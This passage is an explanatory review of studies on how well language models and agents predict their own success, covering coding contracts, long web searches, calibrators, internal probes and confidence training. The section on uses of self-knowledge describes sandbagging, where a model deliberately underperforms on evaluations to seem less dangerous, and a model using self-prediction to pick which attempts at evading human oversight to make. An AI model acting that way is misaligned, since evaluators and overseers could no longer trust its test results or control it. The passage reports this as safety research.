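Over nine contracts, the model with some skill would earn $1.35 on average, compared with $4.50 with perfect foresight. Declining contracts increases earnings only if a model already has some idea of which tasks it will fail. Declining at random doesn't help, because the model gives up as many wins as losses.

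### Why profits rose

The Claude Sonnet models learned the most. As the failures accumulated, they became substantially less overconfident, accepted fewer contracts and earned more. An earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also lists GPT-4.5 as a model that improved. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Most of the other models lowered their confidence only slightly and remained too willing to take contracts they would fail. The models that improved were still overconfident after nine contracts.

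Profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. They became hardly any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A hypothetical model shows how profits can rise without any new insight into the tasks. It gives itself a 90% chance of solving each contract in one half and an 80% chance for each in the other half, but actually solves 65% of the first group and 35% of the second. Because it accepts any contract with an estimate of at least 70%, it takes them all and earns nothing. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by 15 points, to 75% and 65%. It then declines the second group and earns $0.15 per contract offered.

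The ranking of the contracts has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.65. The model is also still overconfident, with an average estimate of 70% and an actual success rate of 50%. But its estimates were close to its threshold for accepting a contract, so a modest drop in confidence changed half its decisions. Barkan and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. Experience corrected part of the Sonnet models' calibration error, which was enough for them to use the discrimination they already had.

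The researchers also checked whether the models acted on the probabilities they reported. They grouped contracts by how much money the model had when offered each one, then found the stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A single cut-off for each amount of money correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. So the models chose fairly consistently, and they lost money because their probability estimates were too high.

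The cut-offs also indicate how much a model dislikes losing. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If p is the stated chance of success at that point, w is the model's money, and u(w) is how much the model values having it, then

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Someone who dislikes losing a dollar as much as they like gaining one has a cut-off of 50%. With a cut-off of 70%, as in the example, 0.7 times the weight of a gain equals 0.3 times the weight of a loss, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. By this measure all the models were averse to risk, and most became less so once they were more than $2 in debt. Barkan and colleagues tentatively compare this change with prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they are losing.

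This calculation assumes, though, that the models act on the probabilities they state. A model that reports 70% but acts as if its chance were 50% would have the same cut-off without any aversion to losses. The models' consistency shows that their stated confidence is closely related to whatever drives their decisions, but not that the stated probabilities are the ones they act on. The paper's explanation of the higher profits also changed, from greater risk aversion in the earlier version to lower overconfidence in the later one.

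The prompt also told the models to take particular care to notice contracts they had accepted and failed, and said that such failures meant they had been overconfident and should be more judicious. A model that became more selective may have been following this advice more than drawing its own conclusion from the results. The change was also confined to the context. Each sequence started afresh, so the experiment can't show whether a Sonnet model would remain cautious in a new conversation.

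### Confidence during longer repairs

In the third experiment, the models worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require an agent to fix a reported problem in an existing codebase. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or Python code. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the problem with the calls it had left, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that they would judge it on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether it fixed the problem.

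The Claude Sonnet models, which had learned most from the contracts, grew more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so it became better at separating successes from failures. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail kept rising, and by the later steps this separation, measured by AUROC, was worse than at the start. Several Sonnet models recovered some of it when they looked back on the finished work. GPT-4o was the only model to reduce its overconfidence substantially, although it was the weakest at programming of the models tested.

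These results are compatible with the contract experiment. A model that fails a contracted task gets clear evidence about its judgement, while an agent in the middle of a repair sees mainly its own progress, which it can easily mistake for success. Barkan and colleagues could switch reasoning on for some models here because SWE-Bench tasks take too many steps for a model to solve in hidden reasoning before its first estimate. They expected reasoning to help, but the reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others, and some were worse. The lack of reasoning is therefore less likely to explain the overconfidence in the first two experiments. This result doesn't show how reasoning models would respond to the contracts, and the researchers suggest repeating that experiment with longer tasks.

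Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend with newer models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. They showed an agent the first 25%, 50% or 75% of another agent's work and asked it to estimate the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. Its success rate was 27%, so it ended up underconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also became less confident as the work went on, but remained overconfident.

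The growing doubt was a poor guide to which tasks would fail. Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 points on tasks that failed. The difference from the Sonnet models may have more to do with the procedure than with the newer models. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to read an unfinished record and told it to consider signs of confusion.

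### What better self-knowledge could be used for

An agent that knows its limits can decline work or ask for help before it does damage, but the same ability could also help it cause damage. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. Suppose a model's target is 50 out of 100. It gets 50 questions wrong on purpose and attempts 50 that it expects to get right. If it gets only 35 of those right, it scores 35. The researchers expect current models to fall significantly short of their targets, which evaluators could probably detect, whereas a model with accurate confidence could hit its target.

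Similar reasoning applies wherever a failed attempt has serious consequences, such as when a model tries to evade human oversight or someone uses it for a crime. A model that could predict its failures would know which attempts to avoid. The contract experiment used harmless tasks, but it suggests that some models can already get better at choosing what to attempt after a few failures. The researchers propose also measuring confidence on tests of dangerous abilities.

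### Do newer models underestimate themselves?

A year after the contract study, a small test found that newer models made the opposite mistake about their abilities in general. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, questioned the latest Claude and OpenAI models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Variengien left out the system prompt, the opening instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name and version. Variengien first asked each model which AI model it thought it was. The model could give several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities did not have to add up to one. The models recognized their family, such as Claude, but not their size or version within it.

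Variengien also asked the models how capable they were, using a score called Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest tier. In fact, Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

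The models then got free access to the web and to programming tools so that they could test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released after that date. That inference is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about the AI industry rather than on how well the model just did on a test.

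Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mostly from what its training text says about earlier, weaker models. During later training, the model attempts millions of hard tasks and receives rewards for success, yet it seems to retain no knowledge of how well it did. This is a hypothesis from a post Variengien labels "Quick experimental results", but it fits the way the estimates changed. Self-testing may also have had little effect because it is hard to turn a few solved problems into a score on the index. If a model solves everything it tries, it learns only that its ability is above a certain level.

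The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that models went from overconfident in 2025 to underconfident in late 2026. To decide on a contract, a model must judge whether it can write a particular function. To estimate its index score, it must also know how the scale works and where other models stand on it, including models released after its training data ended. A model can therefore overestimate its chance of writing a function and still underestimate its rank, particularly if it compares itself with older models. Removing the system prompt also took away the best clue to its rank that a model has in ordinary use.

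A high rank also doesn't guarantee success at a given job. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 could therefore greatly underestimate its rank among AI models and still be overconfident about such a task.

The same model can err in both directions on the same tasks. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Opus 4.5 underestimated its chances after seeing three-quarters of the work, but after seeing the finished change it gave an average estimate of 61%, more than twice the actual success rate. Estimates fell when the researchers told the reviewing models to look for bugs instead of asking whether the change was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by an average of 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for those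 that didn't, so the new wording did not make it better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 lowered theirs more for the faulty changes, but with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that current models answer questions when they should abstain and also call tools for trivial tasks they could do unaided. These unnecessary tool calls are only indirect evidence of low confidence, since training may have rewarded models for calling tools.

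On this evidence, the change of question explains more than any change in the models. The programming results from February 2026 still show overconfidence before and after the work, and Variengien's test did not measure confidence in individual tasks. But the programming results are for models several versions older than Fable 5.2, so they can't rule out a real shift since then. If newer models have become underconfident about individual tasks, the contracts would do little to correct them, because a model that declines a contract gets no feedback on whether it could have done the work.

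## Predicting failure during long tasks

Each coding contract covered one function, so a wrong estimate wasted little work. An agent researching a hard question on the web may take dozens of steps before it answers, and a reliable warning of failure halfway through could help it avoid wasting the remaining steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' stated confidence provides such a warning. In the paper's calibration check, average confidence halfway through a run was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with a correct answer. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

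### Confidence during a long search

The test used 646 questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times. They could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls, and another model marked their answers.

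Every tool call had a 0-to-100 confidence field, which the agent filled in after its reasoning. The agent was instructed to rate how likely the step was to return valuable, relevant information, not how likely it was to answer the question correctly. An agent can reasonably be 77% sure that its next search will find something useful and much less sure of its final answer. If the 77% came from this field, the wording of the instructions explains part of the gap between confidence and success.

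Li and colleagues also tried two versions that did ask for the chance of reaching the correct answer, one during the run and one in a separate call after each step. Using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they checked how well confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones, which matters more for an early warning than the average confidence. The original and both new versions ranked runs poorly until shortly before the end. The original wording had these AUROC scores for runs of at least 11 steps, averaged over the three benchmarks:

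| Model | 20% of the way | Halfway | 70% of the way | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

A harness could flag a run as likely to fail whenever the agent's stated confidence is below 80%. Halfway through, 68% of flagged runs would fail, but so would 62% of all runs, so the flag would add almost no information. At the end, 95% of flagged runs would be failures, but the harness would still miss more than half of all failures. Signals based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did no better early on, and neither did classifiers that combined them with stated confidence.

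The researchers say this happens because agents often change direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then tried the Nobel Prize instead, and then combined the two clues. Its confidence had dropped to 55% by the time that search led to the right person. The early confidence figures applied to searches the agent soon abandoned, so they gave little indication of how the run would end.

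On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the switches they found by hand. For GLM-4.7, confidence just before the last switch had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, depending on the difficulty of the question. Five steps after the switch, it was 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the improvement may have come from being closer to the final answer. The last switch can also be identified only after the run has ended.

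Coding agents gave better early estimates. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, three of the same models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through, compared with about 0.59 on the research questions. Only half of the runs contained a switch. Early confidence may have predicted the outcome better in the coding tasks because a command can change files that later steps depend on, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without affecting later steps. In the SWE-Bench experiment, however, the Claude Sonnet models became worse at separating successes from failures in the later steps, so the Terminal-Bench result doesn't apply to programming in general.

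The record of a search contains some early evidence of failure. GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence predicted the outcome better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### Calibrators and internal probes

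A separate program can also estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one that reads how probable the model considered each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The program turns the whole run into 48 numbers, called features. Of these, 19 describe how the probabilities change from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are within a step, and five describe the run's length and shape. A logistic regression then converts the features into a confidence:

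confidence = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the list of features, w is a list of weights learned from runs with known outcomes, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One version of the calibrator keeps only the features that help most and needs just a few hundred runs for training.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
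|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The calibrator almost eliminated the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam but barely improved the ranking, much like subtracting 0.28 in the earlier example. On GPQA, adjusting the last step's average token probability with one fitted number lowered its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14, achieving most of the reduction. The 48 features were more useful for ranking, where this much simpler correction scored only 0.61.

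Zhang and colleagues also tested calibrators on benchmarks they had not been trained on, with mixed results. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a calibrator trained on that benchmark, and its calibration error was three times as high. A calibrator trained on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that benchmark, but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. The signs of failure it had learned were still useful for ranking runs, but its confidence was poorly calibrated because it reflected the success rate on MMLU-Pro.

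The researchers then trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. The general calibrator had a slightly lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA itself (0.12 against 0.14), but it ranked runs less well (an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69).

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to predict whether an agent succeeds. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The Action Representation Probe takes the last layer's representation at the end of every action, averages these over the run and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression predicts success from those numbers. A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far and in which direction the representation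 moves between reasoning, action and feedback.

They tested three small open coding models on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with at most ten turns per task. On the same runs, the action probe had a higher AUROC than Zhang and colleagues' calibrator in eight of nine comparisons, including 0.84 against 0.74 for the largest model on SQL tasks. The movement-based method had a higher AUROC than the calibrator in only five. The action probe's advantage was in ranking, and its calibration error was lower than the calibrator's in only five of the nine comparisons.

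The probe requires access to the model's internal computations, while the calibrator needs only token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested their probes within each type of task, so their experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on SQL would work on Bash. They also recorded only one run per task, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing hard tasks without detecting how the run was going.

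Both of these methods use a completed run. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports a similar probe that works much earlier in a run. For a Qwen-2.5-7B agent in TextCraft, a crafting game, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. For a smaller Qwen agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, it started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. These scores also mix runs from different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain much of them.

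### Easy tasks can make a predictor look good

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that attempted two repairs to Django, a web framework, ten times each. It succeeded nine times at the first and once at the second. A predictor could give every attempt at the first repair a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, without using data from any individual run.

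Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the success is at the easy repair and the failure is at the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both attempts are at the same repair, so they tie and each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the success is at the hard repair and the failure is at the easy one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same repair.

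AUROC measures how often a predictor rates a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one, and 0.5 is chance. In the larger collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate a typical AUROC were runs from different tasks or different models. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, including those that read internal representations. Failure was easier to predict later in the run and for weaker agents.

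Zhang and colleagues' results hint at the same effect. Their calibrator had an AUROC of 0.84 when trained and tested on seven benchmarks together, but averaged about 0.72 on the individual benchmarks. Five features describing only the length and shape of the run were enough to reach 0.78. The pooled calibrator probably did better by identifying which benchmark a run came from, since success rates differed so much between benchmarks.

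### Rewarding confidence by the outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to give better estimates, then checked how much of the improvement came from recognizing hard tasks. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. At each step in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent chose an action and then stated its confidence that the episode would succeed.

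Let c be the confidence at a step, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let Y be 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent's reward for that step's estimate is

1 − (c − Y)².

An estimate of 80% scores 0.96 if the episode succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. The outcome determines the score for every step, including the first, because several actions may be reasonable at any point and only the result shows whether the attempt worked.

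The agent earns the most on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of success is p. The agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects uncertainty that the agent can't remove by changing its estimate. The last term penalizes error in the estimate and is zero only when c = p. If the true chance is 20%, an agent earns 0.84 on average by reporting 20%, 0.80 by reporting 0%, and 0.48 by reporting 80%.

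The square matters because, with a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, an agent with a 20% chance of success would average 0.68 by reporting 20% and 0.80 by reporting 0%, so it would do best to exaggerate its doubt. Hathidara also tried this version and four other alternatives. All six ranked recorded WebShop steps about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. This doesn't mean that all six would be equally well calibrated, since exaggerated estimates can still be in the right order.

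During training on live episodes, the agent made six attempts at each task. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO then compared each attempt with the others in its group. The amount by which training encouraged or discouraged a step was

(Y − average Y) + (r − average r),

where r is the step's reward for its estimate and the averages are over the group. The first part favours actions from attempts that succeeded, and the second favours estimates that scored better than usual.

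The actual reward r also included a small bonus for writing the confidence in the right format and another to discourage the agent from always answering 0% or 100%. In the simplest version, the second bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. This slightly changes the report that maximizes the combined reward, from p to (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent with a true chance of 20% should report 29%. None of the live experiments used the squared reward without such an addition.

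### Four ways to measure AUROC

In these experiments, AUROC compares individual steps. A step from a successful episode may have higher confidence than a step from a failed one because the task is easy, because the two steps come from different stages of their episodes, or because the attempt is going well. Hathidara used four versions of the measure to separate these explanations.

Pooled AUROC compares any step from a successful episode with any step from a failed one, so all three reasons can raise it. Between-task AUROC first replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task. Two steps from the same task then always tie, so only differences in difficulty between tasks can raise the score above chance.

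Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for the task's difficulty but not for the step each attempt has reached. Depth-matched AUROC controls for both by comparing these attempts only at the same step number. If the successful attempt has higher confidence at step 4 than the failed attempt did, neither task difficulty nor step number can explain the difference.

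The stage matters because failed episodes tend to be much longer. The untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its ALFWorld episodes, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful ones, so its failures were about four times as long on average. For example, if a successful attempt takes ten steps and a failed one takes 30, and confidence starts at the same level in both and falls by one point at every step, the two attempts have the same confidence at each of the first ten steps. The depth-matched AUROC is therefore 0.50. The within-task AUROC also includes the failed attempt's 20 later steps, which all have lower confidence, so it is 0.83.

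A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, without the agent's confidence, could therefore do very well. In the experiments on recorded episodes, such a predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and 0.80 in WebShop. But it would have been of little use for deciding whether to continue, because nobody can tell that a run is long until it has used up the steps.

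### What the agent learned from recorded episodes

For the recorded episodes, Hathidara trained a separate agent in each environment. The agent saw the beginning of an episode, produced an action and a confidence, and received a reward based on how the recorded episode had ended. It never faced the consequences of its own actions. Each task had only one recording, so only the pooled measure was available.

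| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence, with their influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful episode, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. The trained confidence still predicted success somewhat after controlling for step number and output length, whereas the untrained confidence had almost no predictive value. However, the WebShop test had only about 20 steps from successful episodes, so its scores are imprecise.

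Part of the improvement came from learning to state a confidence at all. The untrained model often left it out, and the analysis counted a missing number as 50%, which pushed the AUROC towards chance. On steps where the untrained model gave a number, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. In ALFWorld, a measure of how evenly the untrained model spread its probability over possible next words had an AUROC of 0.74, higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence.

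### What it learned from live episodes

Live training in ALFWorld improved calibration much more than discrimination. Over all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across the four versions of the reward, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05. Rewarding only the format changed neither measure much. Training did not noticeably change the agent's success rate, which stayed at about a fifth of its tasks.

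Much of the gain in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while 5.7% of steps came from successful episodes. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the trained agents. The agent trained with the simplest reward still overstated its chance of success, averaging 16%, because that reward favors less extreme answers. When the true chance is 5.7%, reporting 18% maximizes the expected reward.

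The agent did learn something about individual tasks. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful episodes rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The following table uses four measures to help locate the improvement for the simplest version of the reward. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each episode, and the last row uses all steps.

| AUROC | What can raise it | Before training | Change after training |
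|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Difficulty, stage, quality of the attempt | 0.69 | +0.07 |
| Between-task | Difficulty | 0.83 | +0.04 |
| Within-task | Stage, quality of the attempt | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Depth-matched | Quality of the attempt | 0.63 | +0.03 |

Only the pooled change was statistically clear. Another version of the reward, which encouraged estimates to spread out around the group's average, also produced a clear between-task gain of 0.07. No version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance, a better within-task AUROC in the first three steps. But that comparison used only the 7 to 13 tasks that both the trained and untrained agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

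The clearest change after training was at the first step. In one check of 64 tasks, with the untrained agent set to always choose its most probable answer, it began every task with a confidence of exactly 50% and distinguished between tasks only after seeing the results of its actions. Training raised the pooled AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent could recognize some of the tasks it was likely to fail before receiving any feedback. Its first estimates still didn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

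The reward makes this kind of learning easy. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns a higher reward at every step of every attempt, so the agent can earn a high reward by recognizing the task. It learns to distinguish between attempts only from tasks with both successes and failures, where it must find a difference in how the attempts unfold.

### Whether the training transfers

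Hathidara describes a second live experiment, in TextWorld, as a test of transfer, but trained a new agent there from scratch. The experiment therefore tests whether the training method works in another environment, not whether an agent that has learned to judge its progress on household chores can also do so in an adventure game.

The TextWorld agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%. On tasks with both successes and failures, its within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not improve over whole episodes. An agent rewarded only for the format had a similar within-task score over the first three steps (0.52 against 0.51), so the early gain may not have come from the confidence reward. A live WebShop experiment was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its episodes. A larger model trained in ALFWorld showed only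 a small gain, which could have been due to chance.

### Why it matters which attempt is failing

Suppose the agent repairing Django has learned to state 90% confidence in the easy repair and 10% in the hard one. Both estimates are correct on average, and they would help someone decide which repair to give the agent and which to a programmer. But when an attempt at the easy repair is going wrong, the agent still reports 90% and carries on. If a harness restarts every run with a confidence below 50%, it also stops any attempt at the hard repair that would have worked, and replaces it with a new one that has a 10% chance of working.

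An agent should switch approaches only when it has evidence that the alternative is more likely to succeed. Low confidence caused by a hard task isn't such evidence, because another approach may be just as likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that choosing which tasks to spend tokens on worked better than stopping runs early. Early stopping became worthwhile only when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above the scores of the early monitors they tested.

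Early stopping can still save money when each task gets only one attempt and abandoning hard tasks is acceptable. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict failure from the last three actions and results of a coding run, and tested them on newer agents. For GPT-5.6 Luna, their monitor had an AUROC of about 0.64 at the fifth step, though this score compares runs of different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it let 99% of successful runs finish and reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%, but it stopped only 5% of the runs that would have failed. On part of the harder SWE-bench Pro, it reduced the cost by 24%, but also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

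A better monitor can cost more than it saves. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

For long web searches, it may be better to let the agent finish before deciding whether to start again. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the agent stop and reflect when its confidence drops midway. Li and colleagues found that starting again after low final confidence produced more correct answers than this method for a similar number of steps. A midway drop may only mean that the current search is going badly, and the agent often abandons that search without help.

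## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Hathidara's agent learned mainly to recognize tasks it was likely to fail. A model trained to predict its accuracy on short factual questions may likewise learn only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or it may learn something about its own state of knowledge. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, published in September 2026, Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer found some of each. After training, ten models could predict their accuracy on questions close to their training data. On other questions, their confidence mostly reflected how strongly they favoured one answer, whether or not it was right.

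### Accuracy and consistency

The researchers used multiple-choice questions and had the models answer with a single letter, without any reasoning first. They could then read off the exact probability that a model gave to each option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, so accuracy can take any value from 0 to 1. They also measured output consistency, which is how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

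consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over them. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct:

| Probability of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.98 |
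| 0.1%, 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A model that almost always picks B has an accuracy near 0 but a consistency near 1, the same consistency as a model that almost always picks A.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects; MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions; and a set of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The academic and arithmetic questions each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets. Yax and colleagues assigned whole topics to either training or testing. For example, the models trained on medical subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a single digit. This was much closer to the training topics, which included harder multiplication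 as well as addition and subtraction of single digits.

In training, a model read a question with its options and an instruction to estimate its chance of being right. A probe then converted the numbers in the model's last layer into a confidence between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights to bring this confidence closer to the original model's accuracy. The model can't answer questions with the added weights, so getting both an answer and a confidence requires running it once without the weights and once with them.

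Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test questions, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the measurement method also changed. The untrained models had to write a percentage, since an untrained probe would have produced arbitrary values, while the probe read the trained models' confidence from their internal numbers. The researchers also gave every model plain text without the chat formatting that many of them expect, which may have made the written percentages worse.

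### Medical and arithmetic questions

The models learned different things from medical and arithmetic questions. The table shows how closely the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed its accuracy and its consistency on test questions. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle and retrained the models.

| Test questions | Position of probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
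|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medical | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With the probe at the end, confidence on the medical questions rose almost linearly with consistency. Plotted against accuracy, confidence formed a U shape. It was high when the model reliably chose the right answer, lower when its choice varied, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the same model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, including on problems it consistently got wrong.

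Most of the other models showed the same contrast. On average, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on the academic and medical questions (by 0.12), but more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic (by 0.27).

The difference depended on how similar a test question was to the training questions, not on arithmetic itself. Yax and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. When models were trained on academic or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency on every dataset, even arithmetic. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. To measure similarity, they used a separate model that represents each question's meaning as a list of numbers, and compared each test question with the 100 closest training questions. The greater the distance,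 the more the confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

The two abilities also appeared at different times. On the academic and medical questions, confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both the training and test questions. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The models had apparently learned which training questions they got wrong without learning to recognize other errors. On arithmetic, confidence followed consistency only briefly before it began to follow accuracy on both sets.

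Confidence still followed consistency when the probe was in the middle of the model. The consistency result therefore can't be explained just by the probe reading the answer probabilities, which the model calculates from the numbers in its last layer. The accuracy pattern on arithmetic mostly disappeared with the probe in the middle, so information about performance on familiar kinds of problem may become available only in the later layers.

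### Why consistency carries over and what it misses

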